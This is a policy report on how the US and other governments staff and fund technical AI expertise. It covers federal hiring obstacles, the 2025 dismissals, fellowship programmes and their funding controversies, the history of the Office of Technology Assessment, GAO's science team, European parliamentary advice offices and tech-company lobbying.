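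Hiring is also slow in the American government. The Partnership for Public Service's *How Congress Should Shape AI Implementation in Federal Agencies* (2026) blames a pay and grading system designed in the 1940s for clerical work, personnel offices with no experience recruiting technologists, and long waits for security clearance. A 2024 law requires agencies to test candidates' skills instead of relying on self-assessments, but the Partnership, a non-profit that trains federal AI leaders, says agencies lack the money to do this. They also need trained recruiters to comply.

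Agencies can avoid part of this process with direct-hire authority, which lets them make an offer to a suitable applicant without ranking candidates under the usual detailed rules. The federal personnel office has extended this authority to technical AI jobs until 2028. The law allows it where there is either a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need to hire, so the decision does not prove that the government found a shortage. Brookings found that nearly 33% of AI job adverts used some kind of faster hiring, compared with 17% of other technical adverts.

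According to the America First Policy Institute, the harder task is attracting suitable candidates. Jennifer Anastasoff, who runs the Tech Talent Project, a group that brings technologists into federal and state government, disagrees. She told a conference in November 2026 that pay alone does not keep experienced people away, MeriTalk reports. She suggested that agencies ask themselves whether they could hire an interested candidate within two months, but didn't say how many could.

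### The recruits of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 started a drive to hire AI specialists across the federal government. Brookings reports that officials expected to hire about 250 people by summer 2024 and planned 500 more hires between September 2024 and September 2025. Many of the jobs involved building AI systems for agencies or managing AI projects, though some dealt with the law and the social effects of AI.

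President Trump took office four months into that second period. New federal employees are on probation for up to three years, depending on the agency, and managers can dismiss them more easily during that time. When the administration cut the workforce in early 2025, many of the AI recruits were still on probation, which left them vulnerable regardless of the quality of their work.

Nobody has published a count of how many lost their jobs, and Brookings says the number is unclear. The best-documented example is the IRS, where officials told GAO that the agency had dismissed AI experts with strong qualifications and experience because they were in their probationary period. By September 2025 it had rehired some of them, and others had found work elsewhere. Nearly every member of the Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists at the Pentagon, resigned in April 2025, according to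 the Partnership for Public Service.

In December 2025 the Trump administration announced its own drive to hire technologists, the US Tech Force, which places cohorts of 1,000 people in agencies for one or two years. Most large agencies will get a team of 30 to 40, led by managers from the private sector. Agencies pay the salaries. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to provide $50 million to cover a third of the cost, which implies a total cost of about $150,000 for each member of a single cohort.

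A first cohort of 1,000 would be larger than the Biden drive's target of about 750. It is small compared with the nearly 20,000 technology, data and telecoms staff who left in 2025, and its members will leave within two years. Brookings argues that such schemes work best alongside permanent technical staff, who know the agency and keep its knowledge when each cohort leaves. It also warns of conflicts of interest when people come straight from industry and go straight back. An agency that replaces its permanent specialists with temporary ones may have as many people but much less experience.

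### Thousands of interested applicants

Government programmes with published figures attract plenty of applicants, which suggests that a lack of willing people is not the main problem. The Tech Force received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in its first month, or about 35 for each place. Roughly 11,000 technologists have told Anastasoff's organisation that they would like to work in government, according to MeriTalk. NobleReach, a foundation that places people with technical skills in public service, received 250 applications for the 20 places in its first cohort, 1,300 for its second and 3,000 for its third.

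These numbers are less encouraging than they look, because expressing interest takes a few minutes and does not commit anyone to accept a job. NobleReach's chief executive spoke mainly about young people starting their careers, and "technologist" is a broad label, as it is in Congress. The growth may partly reflect publicity, or a weaker private-sector market for junior jobs. The figures don't separate applicants by skill.

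But a testing body needs few people. If one in a hundred of the 11,000 could do the most demanding technical work, that would be 110 people, more than AISI's technical staff in 2025. That rate is invented, however, and at one in a thousand there would be only 11. The share of suitable applicants is likely to be much higher for jobs that require someone to question or interpret technical claims. The large pool makes a shortage of willing people implausible for those jobs, but it is weak evidence about the supply of evaluators.

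Applicants' interest also doesn't mean that agencies will hire them. The America First Policy Institute notes that in 2018, federal technology specialists over 60 outnumbered those under 30 by four to one. NobleReach's later applicants would do little to change that ratio at an agency under a hiring freeze.

### Four causes

The cases fall into four groups, by why posts stayed empty or lost their staff. "Political choice" means that leaders decided to cut staff or leave posts unfilled. "Budget" means that there was no money for the posts. This is also a political decision, but a legislature can reverse it by providing more money.

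| Case | Main cause | Other causes | Whose AI the staff dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's responsible-AI division | Political choice, at least since August 2025 | Unknown for 2023 to mid-2025 | The government's own |
| IRS | Political choice | Budget cuts | The government's own |
| US recruits of 2023–24 | Political choice | Procedure: probation made dismissal easy | Mostly the government's own |
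| British equality regulator | Budget | None named | Employers, service providers and public bodies |
| AI Office, specialists | Procedure: slow hiring and citizenship rule | Pay | Frontier developers |
| AI Office, lead scientific adviser | Procedure | Pay, probably more important than for junior posts | Frontier developers |

The rows for the AI Office are the least certain, because slow hiring, low pay and the citizenship rule all apply to the same jobs. AISI is a partial check because it has easier rules on all three and hired faster. But it changed all three together, so it is unclear from its success which one matters most. Pay was the most visible obstacle in Italy's failed search for four AI experts, but procedures were also slow.

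The only evidence here about people who oversee frontier models concerns the AI Office, and it comes from journalists, campaigners and consultants, not auditors. The strongest evidence, from GAO, is about agencies that use AI. The IRS's losses do not show that CAISI had similar ones, although CAISI also lost its director to a political decision. The American audits do show that a government can lose its technical staff within a few months for reasons unrelated to pay or the number of qualified people, and testing bodies have no special protection against this.

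### Agencies that have not worked out whom they need

An agency has a vacancy only after someone decides it needs the post. In 2023, GAO recommended that the Pentagon define its AI workforce and set a timetable for identifying who belongs to it. In August 2024, the Pentagon planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 and said it needed more money to finish. It had sent GAO nothing further as of September 2025, and in October 2026 GAO asked Congress to consider ordering it to act. The Pentagon therefore cannot say how many AI specialists it has.

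The IRS had not identified the AI skills it needed. An official told GAO that the agency could not do so until the IRS and the Treasury Department had finished their strategic plans. GAO made eight recommendations, including a workforce plan for AI, and the IRS accepted all of them. Other agencies report similar difficulties in general terms. In evidence that GAO published in 2025, the Department of Veterans Affairs named hiring and developing AI staff among its problems. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies Key Challenges in Federal AI Procurement in New Report* lists gaps in expertise among the obstacles to buying AI.

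The Partnership for Public Service wants Congress to make every agency list the technical jobs it must fill over the next two years and assess what it lost in 2025. Auditors could also use the list to check an agency's complaints about shortages. Germany's estimate is uncertain, but it comes closer to such a list than anything GAO found at the Pentagon or the IRS.

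## What fellowship programmes have achieved

Fellowships let government offices take on technical specialists when they have no money for a technical post or cannot fill one. An outside organisation recruits people who understand a technology, places them in an office for a fixed term and usually pays their salary. TechCongress has done this in the US Congress since 2015. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, places people in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Other programmes called fellowships involve much less, such as weekly classes for staff who already have jobs.

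### How a placement works

Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) reprints Horizon's detailed call for applications to its 2027 cohort. Applicants answer written questions, then go through interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They should know their technology well, but they don't need policy experience or a particular degree.

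Successful applicants keep their jobs from January to March while they train part-time online. They learn how the federal government works, practise writing memos and finish with a weekend in Washington. In April and May they look for a host. Fellows choose which offices to approach, Horizon makes introductions and helps them prepare for interviews, and each office decides whether to take them. Most start work in the summer, almost a year after they applied. That is no quicker than the government hiring that drives candidates away, but Horizon also runs a "rapid response" fellowship for people with government or policy experience who can start sooner.

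Horizon pays the fellow once the placement begins. The base salary is $78,000 for junior fellows, who can work only in think tanks, $130,000 for fellows with a PhD or at least three years' experience, and $190,000 or more for senior fellows, who typically have at least 12 years' experience. Every fellow also gets $17,000 towards benefits and $3,000 for professional development. A fellow on the $130,000 salary therefore costs Horizon about $150,000 a year, excluding training and Horizon's own staff.

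Horizon has raised these salaries since 2023. Most of its fellows then earned $105,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and director, said at the time that he did not want to pay so much that he attracted people who would refuse a government salary afterwards. A senior fellow's pay is now close to $195,200, the most the ordinary federal pay scale allowed in 2025. Senior fellows who want to stay in government will have to find one of its best-paid posts or take a pay cut.

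A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets non-profits pay people who work in Congress and federal agencies, according to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. The host office directs the fellow's work, which in Congress can include drafting bills, briefing members and preparing hearings. Fellows don't always work on the subject they wanted. Victoria Houed, a TechCongress fellow, had hoped to work on consumer protection in 2019 but went to the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and helped write an antitrust report, according to Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026).

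A Horizon placement lasts six months for junior fellows and a year for others, with a possible second term. When the outside funding ends, the fellow can stay only if the office has a funded post. An aide told Politico that the Senate Commerce Committee hired its Horizon fellow full-time. In the model of shortages, a fellowship adds a willing candidate and, for a year or two, a paid position for that person, but it doesn't change the office's permanent budget.

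### The record of the American programmes

The four programmes in the table differ in how much of a person's time they take, so their numbers are not comparable.

| Programme | What participants do | Length | Size | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechCongress | Full-time work in Congress | One year | Nearly 140 since 2015, 15 in January 2026 | Two-thirds of graduates move into public service or non-profits |
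| Horizon Fellowship | Full-time work in Congress, federal agencies or think tanks | Six months to two years | More than 80 since 2022, plus 35 in 2026 | Over 90% of alumni move into full-time policy or government jobs |
| Stanford HAI | Summer jobs in Washington for students | Ten weeks | 12 in 2024 | Examples of work on bills and federal projects |
| Conservative AI Policy Fellowship | Weekly classes and a short memo | Eight weeks, part-time | 20 in summer 2026 | List of 38 fellows and alumni, 15 of them with jobs in Congress |

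TechCongress has the longest record. It probably has 15 fellows in 2026, or about one for every 36 members of Congress. Khan reports that figure from TechCongress's own count, while Roll Call gives 16. If two-thirds of its graduates went into public service or non-profits, that would be roughly 80 people in 11 years, excluding the current cohort.

Some fellows work directly on AI. TechCongress's *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists an engineer with machine learning experience who joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee and is interested in export controls. Its *January 2025 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a computer scientist who worked on export controls for the same committee. These controls determine which AI chips American companies may sell abroad. Without such fellows, Nvidia would be one of the easiest sources of expert advice on the subject.

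Horizon has grown faster. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate*, a job advert, reports more than 80 placements since 2022 and 35 more in 2026, and claims a 100% placement rate. The call for the 2027 cohort gives the rate as "nearly 100%". Many of the fellows work on biotechnology, so the total overstates how many AI specialists Horizon has supplied. The 90% figure covers "policy and government", so it appears to include alumni who work at think tanks.

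Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) started its programme with the university's ethics centre in 2023. It matches students who have taken technical courses with offices for the summer. One fellow, Allison Jia, worked for the Senate Homeland Security Committee on the PREPARED for AI Act, a bill about how the federal government buys and uses AI. HAI's *Tech Ethics & Policy* (2024) reports that she objected to a definition, researched the point and explained her reasoning, and the team changed the text. This is one of the clearest published examples of a fellow's technical knowledge altering a bill, although it rests on her own account. HAI's *AI, Ethics, and Public Service* (2023) also credits the first cohort with helping to develop President Biden's executive order on AI.

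Few of the Stanford students were likely to stay in Washington right after the programme. Jia planned to keep building her technical skills, and another of the three students HAI profiled was considering healthcare start-ups. Both said the summer had made them want to include policy in their later work. A ten-week student programme can reasonably aim for this, but it doesn't fill vacancies.

The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) mostly trains people who already have policy jobs. According to its *Conservative AI Policy Fellowship* page, participants spend two to four hours a week on the course, write a two-page memo and may receive a $1,500 stipend. They need no technical background. FAI now advertises an almost identical course called the *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship*. R Street's *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* page describes a similar six-week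 course for congressional staff, which teaches AI policy "through a market-oriented lens".

These courses aim to teach the first level of skill, asking the right questions, and can do so cheaply because employers already pay the participants' salaries. Both organisations are open about the political outlook of their courses. FAI's alumni include the general counsel of the Senate Commerce Committee and a legislative director in the House. Their jobs are some indication of the course's reach, but the course did not necessarily help them get those jobs.

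Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the parent department of AISI, has fellowships that encourage people in industry to spend a year on secondment in the public sector, according to Transformer. Secondees normally return to their old employer, so the fellowships are better judged by what the department can still do after they leave than by how many stay. The conflict of interest is also greater than in an American fellowship, because a secondee who helps to regulate an industry may expect to be back in it within a year.

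### Why placement and retention rates do not measure effect

Horizon's placement rate shows that offices want its fellows, but they take little risk in accepting specialists they do not pay for. The rate does not show whether they would have hired similar people with their own money.

Retention rates have a different problem, because they include fellows who would have gone into government anyway. In an invented example, 80 of a programme's 100 fellows work in government two years after they finish, so the programme reports 80% retention. But 50 of the 100 would have gone into government without the programme, because they had already decided to leave industry and were applying for jobs. The counterfactual effect, the difference the programme made, is 80 − 50 = 30 people.

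At $150,000 each, the 100 fellows cost $15 million. That is $187,500 for each of the 80 who stayed in government, or $500,000 for each of the 30 who would not otherwise have been there.

A second hypothetical programme recruits engineers who have never considered working for the government. Only 60 of its 100 fellows stay, but ten would have joined the government without it, so it adds 50 officials. A donor who compared retention rates would choose the first programme, even though it adds only 30.

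Even 30 could be too high. If ten of those people took permanent posts that equally good candidates would have filled, the government gained only 20 people. Whether this happens depends on the kind of shortage. An agency that has money for engineers but no suitable applicants gains a person when it hires a former fellow, while an agency with many good applicants and few posts gains little, because the fellow mostly takes somebody else's place.

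The calculation leaves out other benefits. Fellows do a year of work before anyone measures retention, and some of the 50 who would have joined anyway may have started sooner or in better jobs. Leaving can also be a reasonable result, because TechCongress, according to Khan, wants to give people a chance to find out whether policy suits them.

The programmes' published records do not compare fellows with similar people who did not take part, so they cannot show how much difference the programmes made. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment that the charity adviser Founders Pledge wrote for donors, cannot show this either. When it was written, Horizon had just over 50 fellows. All of them had found placements, and everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service, but Founders Pledge still thought it "too early to confidently evaluate" the effect on fellows' careers.

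All the current and former fellows Founders Pledge interviewed felt that Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. But it spoke to only "several" fellows, who had reason to be generous about a programme that had paid them and found them jobs. They may also have meant that Horizon changed their minds, or merely that it made an existing plan easier.

Many fellows were probably already heading for policy careers. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that a programme like his has to select people who will work for public-sector salaries in the long run. This is sensible, but it raises retention regardless of what the training teaches. Some fellows already had policy careers. Open Philanthropy's page on its technology policy fellows includes a man who went to the Brookings Institution, a think tank, after handling AI issues as a senior lobbyist for the American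 Psychological Association. Before that, he had held another fellowship at a federal agency. He could learn a lot at Brookings, but if he stayed in policy, that would be weak evidence that the fellowship had brought him into the field.

A programme could better estimate its effect by comparing its fellows with applicants who reached the last round and narrowly missed a place. If 80% of fellows and 50% of these runners-up were in government two years later, the difference would be a fair first estimate of the effect. Comparing one Horizon cohort of 35 with 35 runners-up would probably detect a gap that large. It could easily miss a gap of ten percentage points, because chance alone can produce a larger one in groups of this size, so the programme would have to combine several years of data.

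The runners-up might also join a different fellowship, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Some people already move between programmes. Harvard's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026) notes that participants in a workshop run by Horizon and FAI have gone on to fellowships at both. Lars Erik Schonander worked for FAI before TechCongress placed him with the Senate Small Business Committee. One person can therefore count as a success for several programmes, so adding up their totals would overstate how many people they have brought in.

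### Whose money pays the fellows?

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It had launched the fellowship and set aside nearly $3 million for the first cohort. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity, and a fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Fortune (2023), summarising Politico's report, described the influence as covert.

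Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared that the fellows would draw legislators' attention away from present harms, such as bias and misinformation, and towards the possibility that AI will one day threaten human survival. She also thought that experts funded by Open Philanthropy could encourage a licensing system that only the largest AI companies could afford to comply with. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest.

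Horizon and Open Philanthropy rejected these claims. Zwetsloot said that Horizon does not pursue particular policies, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks or direct fellows to particular offices. Horizon also says it turns down donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, said the organisation had played no active part in choosing or placing fellows. He also said that rules for frontier models would burden big companies like OpenAI and Anthropic most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into his philanthropic work.

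Politico found one document that is in tension with these replies. In August 2022, Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks" and the long-term effects of technology. It also wrote that it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to share a particular worldview. The passage about catastrophic risks could have influenced who applied, but it does not prove that Horizon screened anyone.

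Politico documented money and personal connections but did not identify a provision that a fellow had written to suit the funder. Several offices said that senior staff supervised their fellows or that the fellows did little work on AI legislation. The companies' interests also differed. OpenAI's chief executive had urged Congress to adopt licensing, while one of Anthropic's founders opposed it. Even if Open Philanthropy gave fellows no orders, it helped decide which subjects Congress would have extra staff for by paying for AI and biotechnology fellows.

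The criticism has also come from the right. A later Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, connects Horizon with effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has taken a particular interest in risks from advanced AI. The article says effective altruists tend to favour export controls on advanced chips, and contrasts their view with that of OpenAI's chief executive. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the fellows simply serve the AI companies, though Open Philanthropy's influence could be a problem whether or not the companies like the result.

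Other fellowships had more direct ties to industry. In September 2023, *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (Akin Gump, 2023) reported that six scientists had joined Senate offices for a year through the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS). Some had worked for technology companies, including Microsoft, Meta and Google. That December, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that big technology companies were helping to fund AI staff in Congress through the AAAS. These companies were helping to pay advisers to the people who may regulate them, so the conflict of interest is plainer than in Horizon's case.

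Levine and Zwetsloot had pointed to AAAS and TechCongress as other organisations that fund such fellows. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, so the three are not fully independent sources of support. Open Philanthropy also funds organisations that study or report on the problem, including Transformer, which has covered these fellowships and their critics, and CSET, where Zwetsloot ran a team studying the AI workforce before he founded Horizon.

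It is now harder to tell who pays for Horizon. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage accounts for individual donors and make grants on their advice, so the filings don't identify the donors. David Skaggs, a former congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, told Politico that where fellows come from should be fully disclosed. Horizon's published list of donors would not meet that standard if it named only the account managers.

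Skaggs's remedy seems better than Stretton's. Anyone who cares enough about AI to pay for fellows probably has views on it, so a ban on work related to a funder's interests would keep most AI fellows away from AI. If legislators know who pays a fellow, they can take that into account when they read the fellow's advice.

Without fellows, many offices would depend more on company briefings. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying last year, Google $16.5 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI $6 million combined. Fellows do deserve closer scrutiny than lobbyists in one respect, because a fellow stays after the meeting to help write the bill.

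### Do fellowships let Congress avoid hiring its own experts?

Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute broadly approves of privately funded fellowships, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government. But he asked Transformer why Congress relies on outside expertise when it "can just hire it itself". Congress sets the size and budget of its own support agencies, so it has more freedom to hire than an agency under a pay cap or hiring freeze.

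Free fellows could make congressional offices less likely to hire technical specialists themselves, since an office that can host a $150,000 specialist for free has little reason to spend its own budget on one. Some offices have hosted several fellows. In the autumn of 2023, Senators Martin Heinrich and Mike Rounds each had one fellow from AAAS and another from Horizon. Senator Ron Wyden had an AAAS fellow that year and a TechCongress fellow in 2026. These offices may also employ permanent technical staff, so hosting fellows repeatedly does not prove that an office depends on them.

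Congress closed its own technology office in the 1990s, long before TechCongress or Horizon existed, so neither programme caused the original loss of expertise. But AAAS has placed scientists in congressional offices since 1973, and these free fellows may have made it easier to close the office and not replace it. Another explanation, according to Transformer, is that few politicians will argue for more congressional staff because voters often assume there are too many already. Ending the fellowships would not change voters' views on staffing.

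The people who run the programmes share Kosar's goal. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress after working as a congressional staffer, told Roll Call that the expertise "needs to live in-house". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that fellowships are too small to meet the need and are not a long-term solution by themselves. They hope that fellows will stay, or that an office will want a permanent expert once it has worked with a temporary one. The Senate Commerce Committee did hire its fellow, but one case cannot show how often this happens.

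An office that relies on a series of fellows also loses time and knowledge with each change. Houed told Roll Call that when she arrived, she knew only what she had seen in the news. She had to learn that influence in Congress depends more on leadership positions, committees and seniority than on good ideas. If a fellow takes three months to learn this and leaves after 12, an office with a new fellow every year loses a quarter of each fellow's time, and nobody there remembers why the last one advised against a particular definition.

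To find out whether its fellows are replacing permanent staff, a programme could ask hosts to pay part of the salary in a second year. Some offices would refuse because their budgets are small. If well-funded committees also refused, that would suggest they valued the expertise mainly because it was free.

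## How legislatures have obtained technical advice

Congress once had permanent technical advisers, who stayed longer than one-year fellows. In 1972 it voted to create the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that worked only for Congress, and it closed the agency in 1995.

The members of Congress who wanted an Office of Technology Assessment worried about depending on the executive branch. In the 1960s, federal departments proposed most large technology programmes and also supplied the experts who testified about them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees took advice from the same scientists who had devised a programme and would spend its money. Critics today make a similar complaint about AI companies.

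### How a request became a report

*The Assessment Process*, from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), describes how OTA studies were requested and approved. A committee chair usually made the request, often with the committee's senior member from the other party. OTA staff checked whether they had the resources and whether interest was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the Technology Assessment Board, which decided whether to go ahead. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party.

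For each major study, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) assembled a panel of experts and interested parties that met two or three times. It wanted the members to disagree and did not ask them for a consensus. Staff and contractors gathered data, held workshops and wrote a draft, which OTA staff and outside experts reviewed. After the director and board approved the report, OTA sent it to the requesting committee, sent summaries to every member of Congress and published it. The reports set out options and their consequences without recommending one.

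Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had about 200 staff, two-thirds of them researchers. About 77 of the researchers (58%) had PhDs. About 40% of the researchers were hired temporarily for a particular study, which let OTA cover subjects from nuclear waste to education without keeping a permanent expert on each.

The US Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 publications, counting background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. By the end it cost about $22 million a year, or $45 million in today's money, according to Transformer.

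The most common criticism of OTA was that it was slow. A full assessment took one to two years, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said that reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. The reviews that made the reports trustworthy took up much of that time. OTA tried to compensate with briefings, testimony and shorter papers.

Some Republicans also thought OTA was biased, especially after it criticised President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's independence and quality controls but accused some of its staff of trying to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a Democratic congressman and physicist, later said OTA had simply concluded that the technology would not work as claimed.

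### The closure and what followed

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and promised a smaller government. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for OTA's budget, conceded that it had done a good job but argued that other agencies could do its work. One proposal would have moved OTA into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer staff and about a third less money. The Senate Appropriations Committee thought a merger would harm the research service, and the plan did not become law.

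The other agencies took over little of the work at first. Congress asked the National Academies, non-profit bodies that advise the government on science, for more studies, but its requests soon fell back to their earlier level. GAO began with one pilot study in 2002, on using fingerprints and similar identifiers at the border. By April 2020 it had published 16 technology assessments, fewer than one a year.

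Congress therefore received much less of this kind of analysis after 1995. It is much harder to establish whether it wrote worse laws as a result, because losing staff and holding fewer hearings might have made it handle technology worse even if OTA had survived. The R Street Institute's *Republicans' cognitive dissonance about Congress* reports that committees have a third fewer staff than in 1994. In a 2019 study for Congress, the National Academy of Public Administration found that the number of hearings fell by 63% between the Congress elected in 1978 and the one elected in 2014.

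Members of Congress may also have closed OTA because they had already come to value expert advice less, which would have made them more likely to ignore whatever advice they still received. Even a clear change in the quality of laws in 1995 would be open to dispute, because there is no agreed way to measure it.

A better test would compare committees that requested many OTA reports with those that requested few, before and after the closure. If bills from the first group needed more technical corrections after 1995 and bills from the second did not, the closure would be a plausible cause. Even this would not be conclusive, because the committees that used OTA most may have differed in other ways, such as having more members interested in science. The evidence in the Congressional Research Service's history of OTA is mostly the opinions of members, former staff and critics.

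The National Academy of Public Administration also questioned whether more reports would help. It found that Congress lacked "absorptive capacity", the ability to understand and use advice, and recommended adding technical advisers to committee staffs and strengthening GAO. A 2019 report from Harvard's Belfer Center reached a similar conclusion.

### GAO's science and technology team

GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA) in 2019 with 49 staff. It had 129 by July 2022, according to GAO (2022), and GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) projected 175 for 2025. The team has published 32 technology assessments, about five a year, and 53 two-page explainers. In 2024 it also gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. The consultations help with the slowness that was a problem at OTA, because a staffer with a vote next week can ask a question without commissioning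 a study.

STAA is still not a full replacement for OTA. It also audits federal science programmes and writes guides on engineering costs, so not all of its 175 staff advise on new technology. The staff include 41 PhDs in fields such as microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering, about half as many PhDs as OTA had. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that the team is "better than nothing". Tim Persons, then GAO's chief scientist, defended it in The Hill, citing its training for congressional staff and the prototypes it had built with AI and other new technologies.

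The team's size depends on GAO's budget, which House Republicans have tried to cut two years in a row. In 2025 they proposed cutting nearly half of it, and Democrats called the proposal retribution for GAO's finding that President Trump had illegally withheld funds. Congress did not adopt that cut. In 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved $611.9 million for the next fiscal year, a 25% cut, Roll Call reported. Even GAO's own request would leave it with about 10% fewer staff than it had in late 2024, so STAA may never have reached 175.

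The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a bill drafted by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, would write GAO's STAA team into law for ten years with $13.4 million a year. The commission, which Congress created to advise it, was still seeking sponsors for the bill in July. The money would come to about $77,000 for each of 175 staff, less than a specialist's salary, so the team would still need part of GAO's general budget. Legal status would not protect the team much either, because Congress stopped funding OTA without ever repealing the law that established it.

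### What would it cost to rebuild OTA?

The law that established OTA still exists, so Congress could revive the office by funding it. The House voted for $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In 2025, 34 representatives asked for the same amount, according to the Center for Study of Responsive Law's *Cuts to GAO, Library of Congress underscore the need*.

Kosar and Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation argued for reviving the office in a 2018 paper for the R Street Institute. Graves now estimates that an equivalent would cost closer to $100 million a year, more than twice OTA's old budget after inflation. He told Transformer that a new office would have to suit a Congress in which committees matter less than they did in the 1990s. That could explain part of the increase, since an office that takes requests from any of the 535 members would get more of them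 than one that works mainly for committee chairs.

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) cost about $225,000 per employee in today's money. At that rate, $6 million would pay for roughly 27 people and $100 million for more than 400. The smaller sum could still be a sensible start. Congress closed another advisory body, the Administrative Conference of the United States, in 1995, revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million, and had doubled its budget by 2019.

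A new office would also need AI specialists, and one that spread 27 people across all of science might have only two or three. Kosar doesn't expect such an office to attract people at the cutting edge of AI, but he thinks staff who know much more than the average legislator would be enough to improve debate. Such staff have the second level of skill and are easier to recruit than people with the third.

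### Germany, Austria and Britain

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has kept its own technology assessment office, TAB. On 10 February 2023 the Bundestag's research committee asked TAB to examine ChatGPT, according to TAB's *Study launched on the impact of ChatGPT and comparable systems* (2023). The committee published the study on 21 April, ten weeks later and less than five months after ChatGPT's release. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) would have needed at least a year for a full assessment.

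*ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023) explains how language models work and what they cannot do. It also covers their uses and risks in business, health, public communication and law, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). A Bundestag committee discussed Albrecht's study with experts at a public hearing five days after publication.

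TAB could work this fast partly because technology assessment researchers had been following AI for some time. It also wrote a background paper, which takes less time than one of its comprehensive studies. The experience encouraged TAB to introduce a short format for urgent subjects. A ten-week study relies on existing research, so this one could explain to legislators how a language model works but could not have measured whether a new model helps people build weapons.

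Legislators who have an independent office still hear from companies. Klüwer (2023) submitted *Thesenpapier zu ChatGPT* to the same hearing on behalf of Germany's AI industry association. Members could compare it with a study they had commissioned themselves, a comparison that congressional staffers often cannot make.

Austria's parliament also received a paper on generative AI in May 2023, *Generative Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), which the Austrian Academy of Sciences (ÖAW) wrote with a German research institute and updated in November 2024. At six pages, it is a modest example of two countries sharing experts, but it is within the means of a small parliament.

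The UK Parliament's equivalent, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, serves both Houses and is best known for short briefings that summarise research without recommending a policy. Civil servants draft more of the legislation in Britain than in the United States, so members of Parliament mainly need such advice to question ministers. The German and British offices therefore show that a permanent office can advise legislators on AI quickly, but not that a similar office would improve American laws.

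### Company briefings and lobbying

Without a shared source of technical advice, congressional offices rely more on briefings by companies and outside groups. Most of the figures below for companies' federal lobbying come from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, and the Anthropic figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* (2026).

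| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | Up 8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | Up 12% |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | Down 2% |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | Nearly eight times as much |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | More than four times as much |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | Up 70% |

These sums cover every subject the companies lobby on, including tax and children's safety online, so they overstate spending on AI policy. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI lobbying in 2025, from clients in all industries. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, on issues including chip exports, cybersecurity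 and AI safety standards.

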